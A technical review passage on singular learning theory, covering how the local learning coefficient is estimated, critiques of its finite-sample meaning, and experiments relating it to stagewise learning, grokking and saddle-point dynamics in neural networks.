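Hitchcock and Hoogland also point out that theory doesn't explain why any of these samplers work. Existing guarantees for SGLD require the gradient to grow in a controlled way far from the minimum, and deep linear networks violate that condition. These networks are also a limited test because their λ always equals half the number of independent constraints that define the nearby optimal set, whereas λ can be lower than that in other models. For example, the loss a²b⁴ has λ = 1/4 at the origin, where half the number of constraints is 1/2.

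Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran smaller checks. In one, he fitted a 100 × 100 matrix as a product of two matrices with inner dimension r, for which theory gives λ = −0.5r² + 100r. The estimates followed −0.429r² + 87.3r, which has the right shape, but its coefficients are 13–14% too small in magnitude. Incomplete sampling would make the estimates too low.

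Polynomial regression gave a larger discrepancy. A polynomial model is regular, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, and fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. This is probably because the data barely constrain the higher coefficients. With inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 moves the output by less than a millionth. The degrees also ran up to about 1,000, with only 500 data points. The estimator treats poorly constrained directions as flat, although each would add 1/2 to λ in the limit of infinite data. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs creates singularities, but it can't, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

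No theoretical value of λ is available for most networks. Lau and colleagues obtained λ̂ of about 1,000 for a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights, while a regular model with as many weights would have λ of about 930,000. They advise comparing estimates only between models that share most of their setup. Lakkapragada found that a wide ReLU network chosen to memorize a sine-wave task had a lower λ̂ than a simple linear model built from sine waves. A lower λ̂ in a different architecture therefore does not necessarily mean that the solution generalizes better.

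### What the estimator measures at finite n

Dmitry Vaintrob, who worked with Nina Panickssery on measuring λ̂ in networks that learn modular addition, makes a more general objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that Watanabe's formula is exact for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but argues that real networks may have too many parameters to ever come near this limit. In the worst case, coming near it takes a sample size exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

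Vaintrob also argues that the limit is fragile, because singularities have to be exact. A loss of a⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding 0.0001a², or any other positive multiple of a², changes λ to 1/2. At n = 10,000 the added term has almost no effect on the sampler, so λ̂ stays near 1/4. Moving it most of the way to 1/2 would take more than a billion data points. He expects approximate singularities like this throughout real networks, which would make their true λ close to that of a regular model, apart from the effect of symmetries built into the architecture.

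The algebra behind WBIC shows that, at any β, λ̂ is exactly the slope of F(β) − nβL_n(w*) plotted against log β, with F now computed under the pull toward w*. If the slope is constant over the relevant range, it equals λ and the penalty is λ log n. If it varies, λ̂ describes the geometry only at the scale where the sampler ran, and multiplying it by log n gives the wrong penalty. Vaintrob says that in the cases of interest the slope does not level off as the theory predicts.

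Vaintrob gives two examples. In the first, a Bayesian analysis of modular addition, the leading term of the free energy comes from the distribution of weights across many neurons, not from the neighborhood of any singularity, and its coefficient need not be a rational number. The second approximates a trained weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The singular values of trained weight matrices, which measure how strongly they act in each direction, shrink gradually, following a power law. Watanabe's formula requires a clear gap between the zero and nonzero singular values. Vaintrob reports that without this gap the formula gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he omits most of the calculation.

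The successful tests on deep linear networks don't answer this objection, because the researchers built those networks with singular values that are exactly zero. Murfet considers accuracy at finite n an empirical question, which allows that Vaintrob may be right about some networks. Vaintrob thinks highly of the experiments that use λ̂, but he would call it a heat capacity, the physicist's term for how energy responds to temperature, and drop the assumption that singularities explain its value. On either reading, a change in λ̂ at fixed n, β and γ is evidence that the geometry around the weights has changed.

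Another option is to measure volume at a stated tolerance instead of estimating an exponent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this with the KL divergence in place of the loss, so the method also works far from a minimum. It needs only a few samples, while SGLD needs many passes through the data. However, rescaling the weights without altering the network's function can change this volume, but does not change λ.

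## Whether gradient descent follows the same rule

Watanabe's theorem describes how the posterior changes as the number of data points n grows. In training, the task and the data usually stay fixed while SGD moves one setting of the weights, step by step, down a single loss surface. The formula contains no learning rate, starting point or number of steps. Applying it to training requires assuming that more steps act somewhat like more data, and that SGD tends to go where the posterior concentrates.

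The second assumption has partial support. SGD is noisy, and under some conditions its long-run behavior resembles sampling from a tempered posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, when the labels contain noise, the weights of these networks settle into roughly a Boltzmann distribution, which has the same exponential form as a tempered posterior. Without label noise, the distribution collapses onto the point that noiseless gradient descent would reach. These results describe where training settles, so they don't address the claims about abrupt changes during training.

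### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which later studies have built on. During training, the loss often stays on a plateau near one critical point and then drops quickly to a plateau near another, which they call a dynamical transition. The hypothesis states that every dynamical transition has a matching Bayesian phase transition, between the same two phases, at some value of n. They do not claim the reverse. The posterior can shift from one phase to another, but SGD may never make the same move if the phases are far apart in parameter space or separated by a high loss barrier.

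The hypothesis is weaker than it appears. If constants are ignored, the posterior switches from one phase to another at some sample size n whenever the second phase has a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient. A dynamical transition already lowers the loss, so the hypothesis claims only that the local learning coefficient (LLC) rises whenever the loss drops. It doesn't require the switch to happen at the size of the actual training set, or at any n that corresponds to the training time.

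Chen and colleagues tested this on their toy model, which compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers. In one set of runs, they trained on 1,000 data points for 4,500 passes, starting close to a 4-gon so that SGD would pass several high-loss critical points. In another, they started 400 runs from posterior samples at n = 100. The loss settled at the values theory gives for the polygons, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss fell, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". For the most degenerate polygons, the estimates were negative, so only their order is informative. Neither set of runs started from ordinary random weights.

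Their analysis suggests Bayesian antecedents for all the observed transitions except possibly two, where it was inconclusive. But the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest event in the posterior, never appeared in training. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible but improbable at any one step. The longest chain of transitions ended instead with a move from the 5-gon to a variant in which the unused input has a positive bias. Their losses and learning coefficients give these free energies at the size of the training set, with constants left out:

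| Phase | Loss | λ | nL + λ log n at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 117.1 |
| 5-gon with a positive bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 120.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 106.9 |

On these figures, SGD moved to the phase with the highest free energy of the three, not the lowest. Constants could reverse the small gap between the first two rows, but the variant has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so the sum of its two main terms is higher than the 6-gon's at every n. The move still has a Bayesian antecedent, because the variant's free energy falls below the 5-gon's at about n = 1,600. The hypothesis can therefore hold for a training run that ends far from where the posterior concentrates.

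### Stages in transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC as two transformers trained. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The researchers smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and divided training into stages at the points where the smoothed curve went flat.

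This divided the language model's training into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short sequences. In the third and fourth stages it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The regression model began with the best guess that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialized to its training distribution. Other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, statistics of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, did not show clear boundaries between stages.

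Most of the stages coincided with a recognizable change in the network, which is good evidence that the LLC detects these changes. The evidence for the free energy account is weaker, because the LLC fell during some stages, and a simple tradeoff of higher complexity for lower loss does not predict that. The method also finds the boundaries between stages but does not predict which solution comes next.

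*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* comes closer to a prediction because it compares two known solutions. Each input sequence contains 16 examples of a linear rule with eight coefficients, drawn from a fixed set of M rules. A network can memorize the M rules and work out which one applies, or use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule. Memorizing always gives a lower training loss, but this advantage shrinks as M grows, while the complexity of the memorizing solution should rise. If training resembles internal model selection, networks should memorize directly when M is small, pass through ridge regression first when M is intermediate, and stay with ridge regression for a long time when M is large.

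Transformers with 2.65 million parameters behaved this way. For M between 16 and 128, their error on new rules fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialized. For M of 362 or more, they kept behaving like ridge regression. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks rose with M, and passed that of the ridge networks around the values of M where the fall and rise in error first appeared.

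Two results fit less well. The LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising above M = 32, possibly because they had not memorized the rules completely. And the formula implies that enough data must eventually favor memorizing at every finite M, yet above the threshold no network moved away from ridge regression. Limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference could each explain this, and the researchers could not tell which.

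### An agent in a grid

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free energy formula for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labeled examples. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average reward, replaces loss, and n counts the episodes the learner has seen. The proof covers a generalized posterior. For SGD, the paper makes only a qualitative prediction that regret should fall in sudden steps and the LLC should rise at each one.

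They tested it with a simulated mouse in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The policy usually developed in three phases:

| Phase | Behavior | Mean estimated LLC, 25 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

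If training stopped in phase 2, the agent would seek the corner, even though its designer wanted it to seek the cheese. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs to maximize the share with two transitions; under some other settings, the networks skipped phase 2. In phase 3, the LLC gradually declined while the policy hardly changed. They attribute this decline to SGD finding simpler weights for the same behavior.

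The rising LLC is consistent with the antecedent hypothesis, but also with other explanations. Researchers had already found, without appealing to free energy, that simple networks move from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones. An optimizer that starts with almost no structure and adds one piece at a time would produce the same staircases.

### Changing the data to change the solution

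A stronger test is to alter the LLC and see whether training finds a different solution. *Patterning* does this with transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Nested is the intended rule, and Equal-Count only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Which one gets more posterior weight therefore depends on the LLC. The training data contain no strings with equal counts in the wrong order, so these strings can show which rule a network has learned. High accuracy on them means it learned Nested.

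The researchers estimated how each training string affects the LLC of each solution, generated more strings of the two most informative kinds, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the withheld strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
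| Extra "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, but more for Nested | 0.497 |

Both changes moved training toward the rule whose relative LLC had improved. The second did so in a way the researchers had not planned, since they had meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

This is the most direct evidence that the LLC helps to predict what SGD learns, but new data change the gradients as well as the LLC. An "almost nested" string is correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, so training on such strings directly rewards counting. Faster learning of Equal-Count could then explain the first result without the posterior. The results on the original data also differ from Bayesian inference. Networks that differed only in random seed and data order learned different rules, whereas a posterior puts nearly all its weight on one rule unless the two free energies are within a few units.

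### Grokking

In grokking, a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. The usual example is addition modulo a prime p. A network trained on part of the addition table soon gets every training pair right but fails on the rest, and much later it learns the rest fairly suddenly.

Here the LLC falls while the training loss stays flat. The memorizing solution has a higher LLC and no advantage in loss to offset it, so the sum of the two main terms of the free energy is lower for the generalizing solution at every n. Only lower-order terms could make the posterior switch from one solution to the other. If they don't, the long delay must come from the dynamics of training.

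In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the LLC ranks the solutions, while the optimizer determines when a network moves between them. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units and squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, the LLC peaked, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose, while training accuracy barely changed.

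The decline does not by itself explain why the networks generalize. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC from the training pairs alone, and their formula for memorizing networks treats those pairs as the whole distribution. The λ/n law would then apply only to new samples of those same pairs, but grokking is success on pairs outside the training set.

The account also requires the generalizing solution to be simpler, and their formulas don't show that. For a memorizing network with K hidden units, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or between about 2,800 and 27,100 in this experiment. For a generic generalizing network, λ is K(3p − 1)/2, or about 80,900, which would make the generalizing solution the more complex one. Cullen and colleagues allow for a smaller effective width if the solution uses fewer distinct units, but that width would have to be below 344 for λ to fall below even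 the upper memorizing bound, and 35 or less for it to fall below the lower one.

The comparison is uneven because the memorizing formula holds the input weights fixed and the generalizing formula does not. The generic value is also too high for this task. The full addition table has 53² pairs with 53 outputs each, so the loss depends on at most 148,877 numbers. This limits λ to about 74,400 at a smooth solution of the kind the formula assumes. Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a reference value that real networks may fall below. They found that the final LLC grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts, but the evidence that the LLC falls during grokking comes from the estimates rather than the formulas.

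### Flatness and the Hessian trace

An older idea is that SGD prefers flat minima, and that flat minima generalize better. A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. In the grokking experiment, the trace and the LLC rose and fell together until the networks had generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise.

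The Hessian's trace and λ can diverge because the trace measures total curvature, while λ, for quadratic losses, depends only on how many directions are curved. The loss 100x², in a model with a second weight that has no effect, has a trace of 200 and λ = 1/2. The loss x² + y² has a trace of only 4, but λ = 1. λ can therefore fall while the trace rises, if the loss becomes completely flat in some directions and steeper in the rest. Cullen and colleagues think weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, causes this in their networks. The Hessian also gives zero curvature both in a direction where the loss grows as the fourth power and in one where it stays constant, but λ differs between the two cases.

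### How long a transition takes

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts when transitions happen. Borrowing from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates a reaction's rate exponentially to an energy, he proposed that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorizing and the generalizing solution. He trained 500 networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, and only 168 grokked. Among these, he judged the slope of the fitted line consistent with his hypothesis, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in time. Leaving out the other 332 networks may also have removed the slowest transitions.

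He repeated the test with 60 toy models of superposition and called the result inconclusive. The sign of the fitted slope depended on how he detected the transitions.

The weak fit is not surprising, because in the Arrhenius law a reaction's rate depends on the height of the energy barrier between the starting state and the end state. A reaction that releases a lot of energy can still be slow if the barrier is high. Watanabe's formula gives the free energy of each phase but not of the path between them. Lakkapragada did not measure barriers and lists a method for estimating them as future work. Without an estimate of the barrier, the formula cannot predict whether or when SGD will leave a solution.

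### The missing coefficient at saddle points

The best understood staircases occur in deep linear networks. Levine reviews the exact solution that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found. With suitable starting weights, a two-layer network learns each singular value s of the target separately, and the learned strength a obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Each strength stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. From a starting value of 0.001, a component with s = 2 is half learned after 1.9τ and one with s = 1 after 3.5τ. The plateaus in between lie near saddle points, where the loss is flat to first order but still has downhill directions.

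This explanation of stagewise learning uses only the equations of gradient descent, and it still holds when the gradients are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* finds that SGD learns the components in the same order and mainly changes how long each transition takes. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives equations for the noise's effect and tests them on a network with two units per layer, which passes two saddles before it reaches a minimum. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the optimizer Muon, follows different dynamics on the same kind of network. Free energy depends on the model, the prior and the data, so it cannot account for a difference between two optimizers.

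Deep linear networks would be a natural place to connect the two theories, but the LLC is undefined at a saddle because downhill directions keep the volume of parameters with nearly the same or lower loss from shrinking to zero. The usual estimator still returns a number there. Hoogland and colleagues got stable values throughout training by pulling the sampler strongly toward the current weights, but no theorem relates such values to a learning coefficient.

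Levine's open problem "Opposing staircases", from September 2026, asks for a suitable replacement in deep linear networks, and for a proof or refutation that it rises from each saddle to the next as the loss falls. Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent that describes how fast the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks as ε does. No solution had turned up by early December 2026.

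The smallest example counts against that candidate. A network with two weights, a and b, computes abx, and the target is sx, with s positive. Near the saddle at the origin, the loss differs from its value there by roughly a multiple of ab. The area where |ab| ≤ ε shrinks as ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the solutions, where ab = s, only one direction is steep and the exponent is 1/2. The candidate therefore falls as the network learns. It also cannot exceed 1 at any network's saddle, because the points with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface one dimension smaller than the parameter space. But the LLC estimates that researchers report during training are often in the hundreds.
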